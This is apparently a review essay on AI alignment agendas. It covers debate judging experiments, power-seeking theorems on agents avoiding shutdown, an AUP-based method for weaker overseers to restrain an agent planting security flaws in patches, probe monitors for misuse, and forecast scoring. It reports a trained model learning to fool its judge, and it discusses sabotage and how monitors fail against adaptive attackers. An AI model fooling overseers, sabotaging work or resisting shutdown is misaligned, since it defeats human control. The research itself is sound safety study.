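Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human judges with weaker AI judges on the same material in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. A judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Across five conditions, 507 people took part.

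The table gives the results for judges who were not told what to believe. The last column is the probability of a change this large if debate had no effect.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
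| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who heard a single adviser, so the gain from debate seems to come from having two sides. The size of that gain is less certain, because the people who read debates began well below 50%, the score expected from chance, and guessing again at random would on average have raised their scores towards it. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy after debate.

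The title is too sweeping about AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. The larger models had also probably met most of the facts in training, so debate had little to correct. Carro and colleagues therefore ran a version in which they told half of the AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic and half from a true one. In this version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. No model family was reliably good at judging, and the first set of results did not predict which models would do well in the second.

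These results are compatible with the DeepMind experiment. Carro and colleagues measured whether one debate changes a judge's mind, whereas most of the benefit at DeepMind came from keeping the judge from being fooled over many rounds of training. But the good result with human judges is harder to use in large-scale training, which has to rely mostly on AI judges because people can't read millions of debates.

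Some researchers would replace the contest with collaboration. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look together for the point on which their answers differed, and let either change its answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. Debate was meant to handle dishonest models, but Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally trying to find the truth, and they say that neither method protects against a dishonest one.

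### Whether RLHF had a successor

This record provides a test of Ngo's claim that the promised next step after RLHF never came. That step was to use smarter AI systems to strengthen human supervision. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes it as part of what looked like the leading companies' best plan at the time.

The claim is too strong as a statement about research. One debate protocol has a proof that it resists obfuscated arguments, and DeepMind has trained a capable model using a simpler version of debate and measured a benefit. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes made up problems.

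The claim is better supported when applied to products. None of these papers reports that a developer has trained a released model with debate, though a developer could have done so privately, and Kenton and colleagues call their results an early step. Developers are known to use AI feedback, which is in some sense a successor to debate, but it still depends on a judge that can recognise a good answer. In the DeepMind experiment, a model trained this way learned to fool its judge.

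Developers have also been slow to adopt debate because it took more training steps than using the judge alone and made training harder to run. Where answers can be checked automatically, as in mathematics, checking them works better than either debate or a judge alone. Developers would have the most reason to use debate on tasks without such a check, such as open-ended research, but Kenton and colleagues have not yet shown that it works there.

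## What later work took from faded agendas

Researchers can abandon an agenda and still reuse parts of it. The essay *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggested that distinguishing impact from related ideas would help people design powerful AI systems, even if nobody ever used an impact measure. Almost any research could be said to help later work in this way, so the claim needs evidence: a citation that shows what the later researchers took, a method that both lines of work share, or a statement from someone who did the later work.

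### Turner's power-seeking theorems

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of goals. While working on it, Turner began to develop a theory of what that ability implies for agents with no penalty. He said that work on AUP kept producing this theory.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took up an old argument. Some researchers expected intelligent agents to gather resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals, since both help with most goals. Others thought this view projected human drives onto machines. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state s as

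POWER(s) = [ (1 − γ) / γ ] × average over R of [ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function, V_R(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state. The factor in front converts the total to a reward per step.

Suppose a robot can either enter a switched-off state that it can never leave or go to a hall with three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

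If the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to the off state and the three rooms, the off state gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible arrangements. In the other 18, the robot does best by avoiding shutdown. With a thousand rooms, shutdown is best in one case out of 1,001. The main theorem, proved by Turner and colleagues, generalises this result. For any initial rewards, at least as many rearrangements make it optimal to end in the larger set of final states as in the smaller one.

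The theorem has demanding conditions. The world must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent must act optimally for its long-run average reward. The larger set of final states must contain a copy of the smaller one. "Most" also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to pick good rewards. They showed where optimal agents tend to end up, but not that such agents would take power from people. In one of their examples, seeking power on the way is a detour for most rewards.

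Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They considered any decision procedure that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its parameters. If more of those outcomes require the agent to stay switched on than don't, most parameter settings will produce an agent that stays on. The result applies to any agent that chooses based on expected utility, and to some that choose much less carefully.

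### The dispute over their worth

In the discussion of *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Krakovna asked Turner why he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. He replied that the work was better than nothing, but he could not imagine anyone looking back and saying that alignment would have failed without it, though he added that this test can make good research look pointless too. Krakovna could imagine it, because she thought researchers might build on the theorems to design systems with no incentive to seek power, or with only a safe amount. She had also often referred DeepMind colleagues to the power-seeking paper, because machine learning researchers took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older informal arguments.

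Turner later regretted that kind of influence. By October 2024 he sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper, because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are a guide to what training produces. Training uses reward to adjust an agent, but the resulting agent may not be trying to get reward at all. If he is right, some of the people the paper persuaded concluded more from it than it proved.

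Other critics focused on the theorems. One reader who had spent a long time on them complained that Turner and his co-authors had not properly explained their limits, for example that the results generally fail in worlds with random events. Turner himself had softened an early claim in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, calling one of the relationships he had shown "a bit tautological". The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. The broader argument that AI will disempower humanity also needs premises about what people will build and deploy, which cannot be derived from a theorem about optimal choices.

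The theorems replaced a vague intuition with a statement that people could check and criticise, but no one has shown that they predict how a trained model behaves.

### AUP's penalty as an oversight method

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) explicitly reuses AUP's penalty to let weaker models restrain a stronger agent. AUP had to compute a Q-value for every auxiliary goal, which is hard outside a small simulated world. Overman and Bayati replace the Q-values with any score an overseer can give.

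1. The agent proposes several actions and scores the usefulness of each, U(a). One option is a cautious fallback, a₀, such as doing nothing.
2. Each overseer i gives every action a score, q_i(a).
3. The system picks the action with the highest value of U(a) − λ × Σ_i |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|.
4. Afterwards it observes a loss ℓ between 0 (harmless) and 1, and adds η × (ℓ − α) to λ. Here α is the rate of harm that the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

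If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful action, so λ rises overall when more than one action in 20 does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + [ (λ_max − λ₀) / η + 1 ] / n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_max is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the fallback. If λ_max were 3 and λ₀ were 0 in the example above, the limit would be 16% after 100 actions and about 6% after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It assumes that the fallback is always harmless, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, and that someone observes the harm after each action. Delayed or noisy observations weaken it.

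In the main test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security flaw, and the hastiest served as the fallback. Ten overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each patch and four random files from the project.

| Target rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Issues solved | Issues a coin would solve |
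|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The actual rates stayed close to the targets or below them. The last column, calculated from the first and last rows, gives the average result of ignoring the overseers and choosing between the hasty patch and the thorough one with a biased coin, set to accept the same share of flawed patches. Using the overseers' scores gained between one and four issues out of 300 over the coin, which is weak evidence that the penalty picks out sabotage. Unlike the coin, the method can adjust to new conditions. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80%, the method stayed within about two points of its target, while an adaptive majority vote overshot by much more.

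Part of the problem may be that the penalty uses an absolute value. AUP penalises gains as well as losses because a gain in what an agent can do may be dangerous. Applying the same penalty to overseers' scores means penalising a patch for scoring higher than the hasty one.

The second test used text adventure games in which people had labelled unethical choices. In one game, setting a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's score. The fallback in this test was the action with the fewest violations, so the system needed a way to detect violations before it acted.

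Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suited to very rare catastrophes, which Turner had hoped AUP would help with.

### Probes as monitors

Developers now use supervised probes to catch misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed probes Google deployed in public versions of Gemini. The published experiments concern requests for help with cyberattacks. A second language model can screen such requests, but it may double the cost of serving them. A probe is much cheaper because it reads activations the main model has already computed.

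Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If 20 of a prompt's 10,000 text fragments form a malicious passage and score +5 while the rest score −1, the average is about −0.99. A probe that averages the scores would therefore classify the prompt as harmless. Kramár and colleagues got better results from probes that take the highest score, or the highest average over a short window.

The best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Accuracy was highest when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to the language model, though the error bars were wide. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

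This is a success for reading activations, but little of it is due to contrast-consistent search (CCS). Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016, six years before CCS. Probes trained on labels also outperformed CCS in the original CCS experiments. The reason for avoiding labels doesn't apply here either, because people can recognise a request to write malware.

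Later work borrowed more clearly from the study that found SAEs disappointing on 113 datasets. In that study, Kantamneni and colleagues used a single-head attention probe, which learns which parts of a prompt to weigh most, as a baseline for SAEs. Kramár and colleagues at Google credit them with introducing the probe and built on it. Engels and Nanda worked on both papers.

### Stricter baselines

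Recent papers also use the kinds of tests that gave disappointing results for earlier methods. Canavan and colleagues' test with a planted opinion resembles one the DeepMind team used against CCS, and Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with nearly random directions.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for harmful requests with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. The probes clearly outperformed the classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Without the word classifier, the first result would have looked like good evidence that the probes detected harmful meaning.

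These examples do not show how common such checks have become, and nobody seems to have counted them. Overman and Bayati compared their method with several alternatives, but random choice is not among those in their main results.

### Interpretability in new architectures

Some researchers worry that interpretability will help people build more capable AI. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives two examples. The first is H3, a language model design from December 2022 that replaces attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate one part of a text to another. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation required for attention, but only slightly more than doubles it for H3.

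The H3 paper cited Anthropic's research on induction heads and used its construction to sketch informally how a small attention model solves a memory task. Induction heads are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. The paper on Hyena, which builds on H3, thanked several interpretability researchers and said the work "would not have been possible" without such inspiration.

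The citations show influence, but not how much difference it made. H3's designers credit the earlier work with a sketch of how the old architecture handles one task. That sketch may have shown them what a replacement had to do, or it may have helped them explain a design they already had. Acknowledgements also tend to be generous. The post's author doubted that either paper would do much to speed up AI. A commenter in *interpretability externalities case study* said that, as far as he recalled, no capability advance whose developers had credited interpretability had reached state-of-the-art models. His comment cannot cover whatever later designers took from H3.

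Another commenter replied that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment. The only new alignment method he knew of that had come from it was activation steering.

### Who gets the credit

Turner helped develop steering, which he took up in 2023 after leaving both impact measures and the theorems. He came to it by studying a network that solves mazes. Another group developed a very similar method at about the same time, apparently inspired by its research on a model trained on a board game, so steering would probably have been developed within months without him. A researcher's later successes are also poor evidence for an earlier agenda, because a capable person may do good work after almost any start.

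The essay *critique of the notion that impact follows a power law* argues that nobody can assign the consequences of an action to one person or organisation, because many others contribute to the outcome. That is a good reason not to give AUP all the credit for Overman and Bayati's method, but one can still ask what would change without AUP's contribution. Overman and Bayati took a formula and a way of thinking from AUP, and could have kept their guarantee without either. Their proof would work with any penalty that is above zero for every action except the fallback. They choose their overseers deliberately, so they do not rely on Turner's finding that random goals can make an agent cautious.

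The theorems depend more closely on AUP, because both use a measure of an agent's ability to achieve many different goals. But the informal argument about power dates from at least 2008, and other researchers had published a formal version for a toy setting by 2016. Someone else might have proved a general result without AUP, though perhaps some years later and with a different definition of power.

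The same standard should apply to these benefits and to the harms. If "inspired by AUP" counts as a benefit of impact measures, then H3's citation should count as a harm of interpretability. Discounting both seems more reasonable, because able researchers who work for several years will nearly always produce something that others can cite, whichever agenda they work on.

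## Past predictions about agendas, scored

Researchers argued about most of these agendas before anyone knew how they would turn out, and a few researchers put numbers on their opinions. Readers can use those numbers to check who judged well at the time, without relying on what people remember thinking.

A scorable prediction needs a probability, a deadline, and a test that a neutral judge could apply. "Impact measures will never amount to much" has none of these, so a critic can keep saying it whatever happens. A scorable version might be "There is a 10% chance that a large AI developer will publish a report by the end of 2025 saying it trained a released model with an impact penalty." However, the critic may have cared about something that such a report would not reveal.

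### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For n predictions it is

(1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

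Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim is 70% likely and is right about that. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.30, which is worse.

### Turner's credences and the DeepMind poll

In 2020 Turner ended a series of essays on impact measures with seven claims and how likely he thought each was. He gave a 25% chance that there is a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe, a formula that would specify a safe objective for an agent. He gave a 65% chance that some version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) would solve the problem of side effects for an extremely wide class of real-world tasks, at least for agents less capable than people.

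Three years later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues polled five of the six people who wrote the DeepMind critique of contrast-consistent search (CCS). The five were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly in putting alignment strategies into practice. They were 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of methods that use consistency, without labels, to look for knowledge.

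| Claim | Credence | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide class of real tasks | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| CCS will not directly help alignment strategies | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| The wider family will not directly help either | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

None of the four claims has a deadline, so the score depends on how one reads them. A strict judge would count only what anyone had shown by late 2026. Nobody has published the formula, and the evidence for AUP comes from gridworlds, one game and a recent adaptation for overseeing AI agents. On this reading, both of Turner's claims are false and he averages 0.24, hardly better than someone who gave each claim 50%. A generous judge might accept the adaptation as a sign that AUP extends to real tasks, which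 would lower his average to 0.09. Another judge might call the second claim unresolved and score only the first, for 0.06.

The wording of Turner's two claims makes this worse. He claimed that something exists, and failing to find it can't strictly prove him wrong. The DeepMind claims have the opposite problem, because one useful application would refute them but no number of failures would confirm them.

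For now, both DeepMind claims look right, since CCS and several related methods did poorly in later tests. That gives the pair an average score of 0.05, which would rise to 0.25 if a method from the wider family proves useful. Farquhar and colleagues did say what would change their minds, which is a partial substitute for a test of whether the claims are true. Their examples included evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates, and an objective way to tell whether a method has recovered the model's own knowledge. Later work on CCS has supplied neither.

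The poll also reported on work its five participants had already done and discussed with each other, so their answers are closer to one informed opinion than to five independent forecasts. They disagreed only about whether CCS can pick up the beliefs of people a model simulates. Their experiment on political beliefs had failed to show that it can, but most still gave the hypothesis about 90–95%, and one gave it 75%.

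Turner's other claims are harder to score. He put a 75% probability on the claim that agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world. Nobody can test this safely, and he has since come to doubt the theorems as a guide to trained agents. He also put 85% on the claim that an idealised form of AUP would prevent catastrophe if a conjecture about power-seeking is true, so this prediction cannot be scored if the conjecture is false.

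### Casper's forecasts of an SAE paper

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, came much closer to a proper test. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with a probability. The paper, about Claude 3 Sonnet, came out 16 days later, and Casper scored his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024).

| What the paper would do | Probability | Casper's verdict | Brier score |
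|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether features make sense | 99% | yes | 0.0001 |
| Change behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | yes | 0.0025 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | no | 0.0400 |
| Show that a model run through its SAE performs poorly on unfamiliar inputs, which might suppress hidden harmful abilities | 20% | no | 0.0400 |
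| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | no | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a new bug that the data did not contain | 5% | no | 0.0025 |
| Detect anomalies, such as jailbreaks, from poor reconstruction | 15% | no | 0.0225 |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | no | 0.0100 |
| Make arbitrary edits that nobody had picked by looking at features | 5% | no | 0.0025 |

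The average is 0.022, an excellent score. Everything Casper thought more likely than not happened, and nothing else did.

He used a different scoring rule because he wanted to grade the paper, not himself. The paper earned 1 − p for each thing it did and lost p for each thing it did not do, where p was the probability he had assigned. Its total was −0.74, which is the number of successes, 3, minus the number his probabilities implied, 3.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations, but the shortfall is small. If the ten outcomes were independent and his probabilities were exactly right, the number of successes would typically differ from the expected number by about one.

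Under the same assumptions, the chance that all ten outcomes would fall on the side he favoured was only one in four. He would have expected a Brier score of about 0.10, so he was either somewhat lucky or underconfident. The predictions were probably not independent, since several of the last seven depended on whether Anthropic would compare its method with simpler ones.

Casper also judged his own predictions, and at least one verdict is debatable. He gave a 25% chance to finding and fixing harmful behaviour, but added that the result would have to compete with screening the training data to be useful. When he scored the paper, he treated competitiveness as part of the test. A reader asked why the steering experiments did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that they did count as a demonstration, but that Anthropic had not compared them with other editing methods or fixed a list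 of edits in advance. His standard for usefulness is sensible, but a judge who dropped the competitiveness condition and accepted the steering results as a fix would raise his average from 0.022 to 0.072.

A Manifold market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, later let people bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten predictions by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. People on Manifold trade mostly with play money, and the person who wrote a question usually decides the outcome. The creator of this one presumed that it had not happened, invited objections and settled on "no". The outcome would have been the same with three achievements as with seven, so we can learn little from it about how far SAE research got in the year.

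### OpenAI's four-year goal

Companies have tended to announce goals with dates but no probabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) aimed to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years, by July 2027. The company promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at a very large scale.

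OpenAI said it was optimistic but not guaranteed to succeed. It didn't give a probability, so the goal can't be given a Brier score. The goal can still be tested, because OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it has been solved.

With nine months left, the goal is very unlikely to be met. The team no longer exists under that name, and Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, now runs alignment science at Anthropic. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* quotes Altman in October 2026 as saying "We have not solved alignment" and adding that he believed no other lab had either. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, reports much the same view from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic went further, saying his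 company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Some researchers are more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes one who quit his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. In January 2026 another, David Dalrymple, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. OpenAI's own test depends on persuading the whole field, which is hard when opinions differ this much.

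There has been more progress on the intermediate step than on the goal. Anthropic's automated researchers can already find training methods that address some alignment failures, but only where a benchmark exists to score those methods.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" on an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Missing the 2027 target would therefore not refute the longer forecast.

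The target has a date, although "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. The criterion for meeting it is much vaguer. Checking whether a tool detects most of a model's problems requires a count of all the problems, including those nobody has found. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting problems themselves, as in AuditBench, but the most helpful tool there did not read activations, and SAEs gave little benefit.

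In an update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) says that interpretability methods have become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment. This shows that the methods have been adopted, but the update gives no detection rate. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, from September 2026, describes the field as exciting again after researchers gave up hope of a single technique that would explain everything. Anthropic could still announce that it has met the target, but there is no agreed measurement to confirm it.

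Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a clearer goal for testing the company's own safeguards against misuse, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's internal testing had to produce more substantial findings than its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for ways past the safeguards. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions and three generations of its filters, for 24 pairings in all. The internal method beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. Anthropic again judged the result itself, but it disclosed what it counted.

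### Prediction markets

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* stands at 1% with 218 forecasters. NMorrison (2023) opened it on the day OpenAI announced its goal of solving them. If the deadline passes without such an announcement, a forecast of 1% will score 0.0001. The question is fairly easy to forecast, and its outcome depends on what OpenAI announces, which may differ from what it has achieved.

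Two Manifold markets on OpenAI's Superalignment project closed early. A "yes" on *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* required an advance about as important to alignment as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was to deep learning. The deadline was 2027, but the market closed in May 2024 because its rules counted the team's dissolution as a "no". *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* had a similar rule and closed three days later, after its creator interpreted something Yudkowsky had reposted as a sign that he agreed. One participant had objected that Yudkowsky and OpenAI might not mean the same thing by "the core technical challenges".

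In practice, the outcome of both markets depended on whether a team survived. If its former members had made the breakthrough a year later at Anthropic, traders who bet "no" would still have won.

Two other Manifold questions concern what OpenAI's leaders will say. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* has unusually detailed rules, including what happens if senior leaders disagree. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* has stood at 23% for a statement made after 2027. That seems low, since an uncontested remark in an interview would be enough and Altman made a similar one in October 2026. But only about two dozen people had traded on it, so the price may be unreliable.

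Markets on particular methods are rarer. Manifold listed one titled *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* and another showing a 57% chance that, by the end of 2027, someone would train a model costing over $30 million to be easier to interpret. The second question at least concerns an agenda's influence, regardless of which company or team trains the model.

### A grant to a researcher

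Funders have to make such predictions even if they don't write them down. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) records a $30,000 grant to Turner, with an explanation by Oliver Habryka. Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to achieve much, but he recommended the grant because he admired how Turner had taught himself the mathematics, started on hard problems early and asked for criticism.

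Habryka put little weight on his own view of the field. He had spoken to researchers he trusted who were excited about impact measures. Without their support, he said, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, and would have worried that it might draw attention away from better approaches.

Habryka's doubt about the direction has held up, and Turner came to share it. If "very unlikely" means 10%, Habryka scores 0.01, but he might have meant 3% or 20%. The bet on Turner also looks good, since he later helped develop activation steering.

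One grant cannot show that funding people works better than funding research directions. Turner's grant attracts attention now partly because he became well known. The fund paid $875,150 to 21 recipients in that round, including $50,000 each to Ought and MIRI. A fair test would follow all 21 recipients and the applicants the fund rejected.

### Forecasting skill

Turner, the DeepMind team and Casper together made 14 scored predictions with stated probabilities, ten of them about a single paper. This is far too few to measure skill. If someone makes ten predictions at 70% about events that are really coin flips, seven or more will still come true 17% of the time.

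The sample is also self-selected. Few researchers publish probabilities, and those who do may be more careful than their colleagues, or more interested in being seen to be right. Casper chose his own questions, and he admitted that he had made wrong predictions about interpretability before. His first three forecasts were easy, as he pointed out, because earlier papers had already done what he predicted.

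A crude rule would have beaten all three forecasters by assigning a 90% chance to anything researchers had done before and 10% to any new method achieving something ambitious. On the strict reading of Turner's claims, this rule scores 0.01 on all 14 predictions, compared with 0.24 for Turner, 0.05 for the DeepMind team and 0.02 for Casper. However, the rule has the advantage of hindsight, and in 2017 it would have assigned a 10% chance to learning from human feedback becoming standard across the industry, scoring 0.81 on that prediction.

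The sceptics may have scored well because they judged particular methods accurately, or only because they expected ambitious research in general to fall short. To tell which, several people would have to answer the same dated questions before the results came in, including questions about agendas that later succeeded. Casper's list would have worked well for this if a few Anthropic researchers had also filled it in.

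## Whether agendas declined from evidence or fashion

Turner gave up on impact measures without naming a result that had changed his mind, which looks like a change of fashion. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its experiments when it gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority, which looks more like a response to evidence. But researchers' own explanations are not enough to establish whether evidence or fashion caused either decline.

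### What each explanation predicts

If evidence drove a decline, a decisive negative result should precede it, researchers who leave should cite that result, and interest should return if someone overturns it. If fashion drove the decline, people should leave before any such result, or move together to a newer topic whether or not the old one has failed.

These signs differ in strength. Someone who leaves for a better-funded topic can easily find a negative result to cite. Suppose that departing researchers cite one in 80% of declines driven by evidence and in 40% of those driven by fashion. If the two causes seemed equally likely beforehand, a citation raises the probability that evidence drove the decline only to two-thirds. An early departure could be more informative. If people leave before any negative result in 10% of evidence-driven declines and 50% of fashion-driven ones, an early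 departure lowers that probability from one-half to one in six. These percentages are invented, and there are too few cases to estimate the real ones. Publication dates can also mislead, since a researcher may leave in May because of an experiment that she publishes in September.

An agenda can also shrink because its experimental setting becomes obsolete, a key person leaves, a method that needs less compute appears, or a company changes its priorities. Some of these reasons can also be evidence against the agenda. For example, a linear probe that beats an SAE needs less compute and also gives researchers a reason to doubt the SAE. By contrast, researchers learned a good deal about future AI from the rise of language models, but nothing about whether impact penalties work.

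### Dates, staff and papers

The yearly reviews give the best available counts of people and papers, but they began only in 2023, after both impact measures' first authors had moved on. Their totals are also hard to compare across years. Shallow Review's *Methodology* gives about 200 links for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025, and explains the latest rise with "We looked harder and the field has grown." The reviewers think the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have turned 200 links into 288 by 2025, so most of the increase probably came from better searching. They also changed the categories in 2025, basing them less on charismatic leaders and more on the type of solution.

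Staff numbers are even rougher. Gavin, who led the 2023 review, estimated that about 1,000 full-time staff worked on what later editions call iterative alignment. The 2025 figure is "more than 500", so the number may have grown, fallen or stayed the same. In the last column of the table, the 2023 figures come from his review and the 2025 figures from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

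| Agenda | Main negative result | Departures | Staff and papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | None decisive; the largest test, in 2020, went fairly well | Turner and Krakovna had moved on by 2022 | No yearly review before 2023 |
| Debate | December 2020: obfuscated arguments. 2022: two studies in which arguments did not help readers | Irving had left OpenAI by 2020 and Christiano by April 2021, when Barnes no longer worked on debate | 2025: five papers with "debate" in the title, in a category of 12 |
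| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | March to late 2023: critiques by Roger, Emmons and a DeepMind team | The DeepMind team had lost faith in it by late 2023 | 2023: about 15 staff on activation engineering, including CCS. 2025: 20–40 on extracting latent knowledge, with nine outputs |
| SAEs | By March 2025: poor results in detection, probing and steering | DeepMind's team gave them lower priority in March 2025 | 2023: perhaps 80 staff on ambitious mechanistic interpretability. 2025: 50–100 on sparse coding, with 44 outputs |

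Neither pair of staff figures measures a trend, because the categories in each pair differ. The 2023 interpretability figure covers all attempts to reconstruct a network's algorithms, including SAEs. The 2025 category for latent knowledge includes a software package for CCS, but most of the other work in it uses different methods, such as probes for deception.

The counts show no decline in SAE research. The 44 SAE outputs exceed the 33 that Arb Research lists under reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a network's algorithms. The review year began in November 2024, so some of these papers were started before DeepMind's announcement. But the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues shows that researchers kept publishing after the bad results.

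Some leading SAE researchers took up a newer topic, though this was more a change of question than an abandonment of the tool. The 2025 review lists Nanda of DeepMind and Bricken of Anthropic under model diffing, which studies how fine-tuning changes a model. At least three of the papers there concern crosscoders, which are SAE-like dictionaries fitted to two models at once.

### Ngo's account of incentives

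Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that many people in AI safety want to "pull some lever that feels important" and favour arguments that justify it. The important levers tend to come with money, prestige and closeness to power. He includes himself in this criticism, saying that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also once voted down a post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

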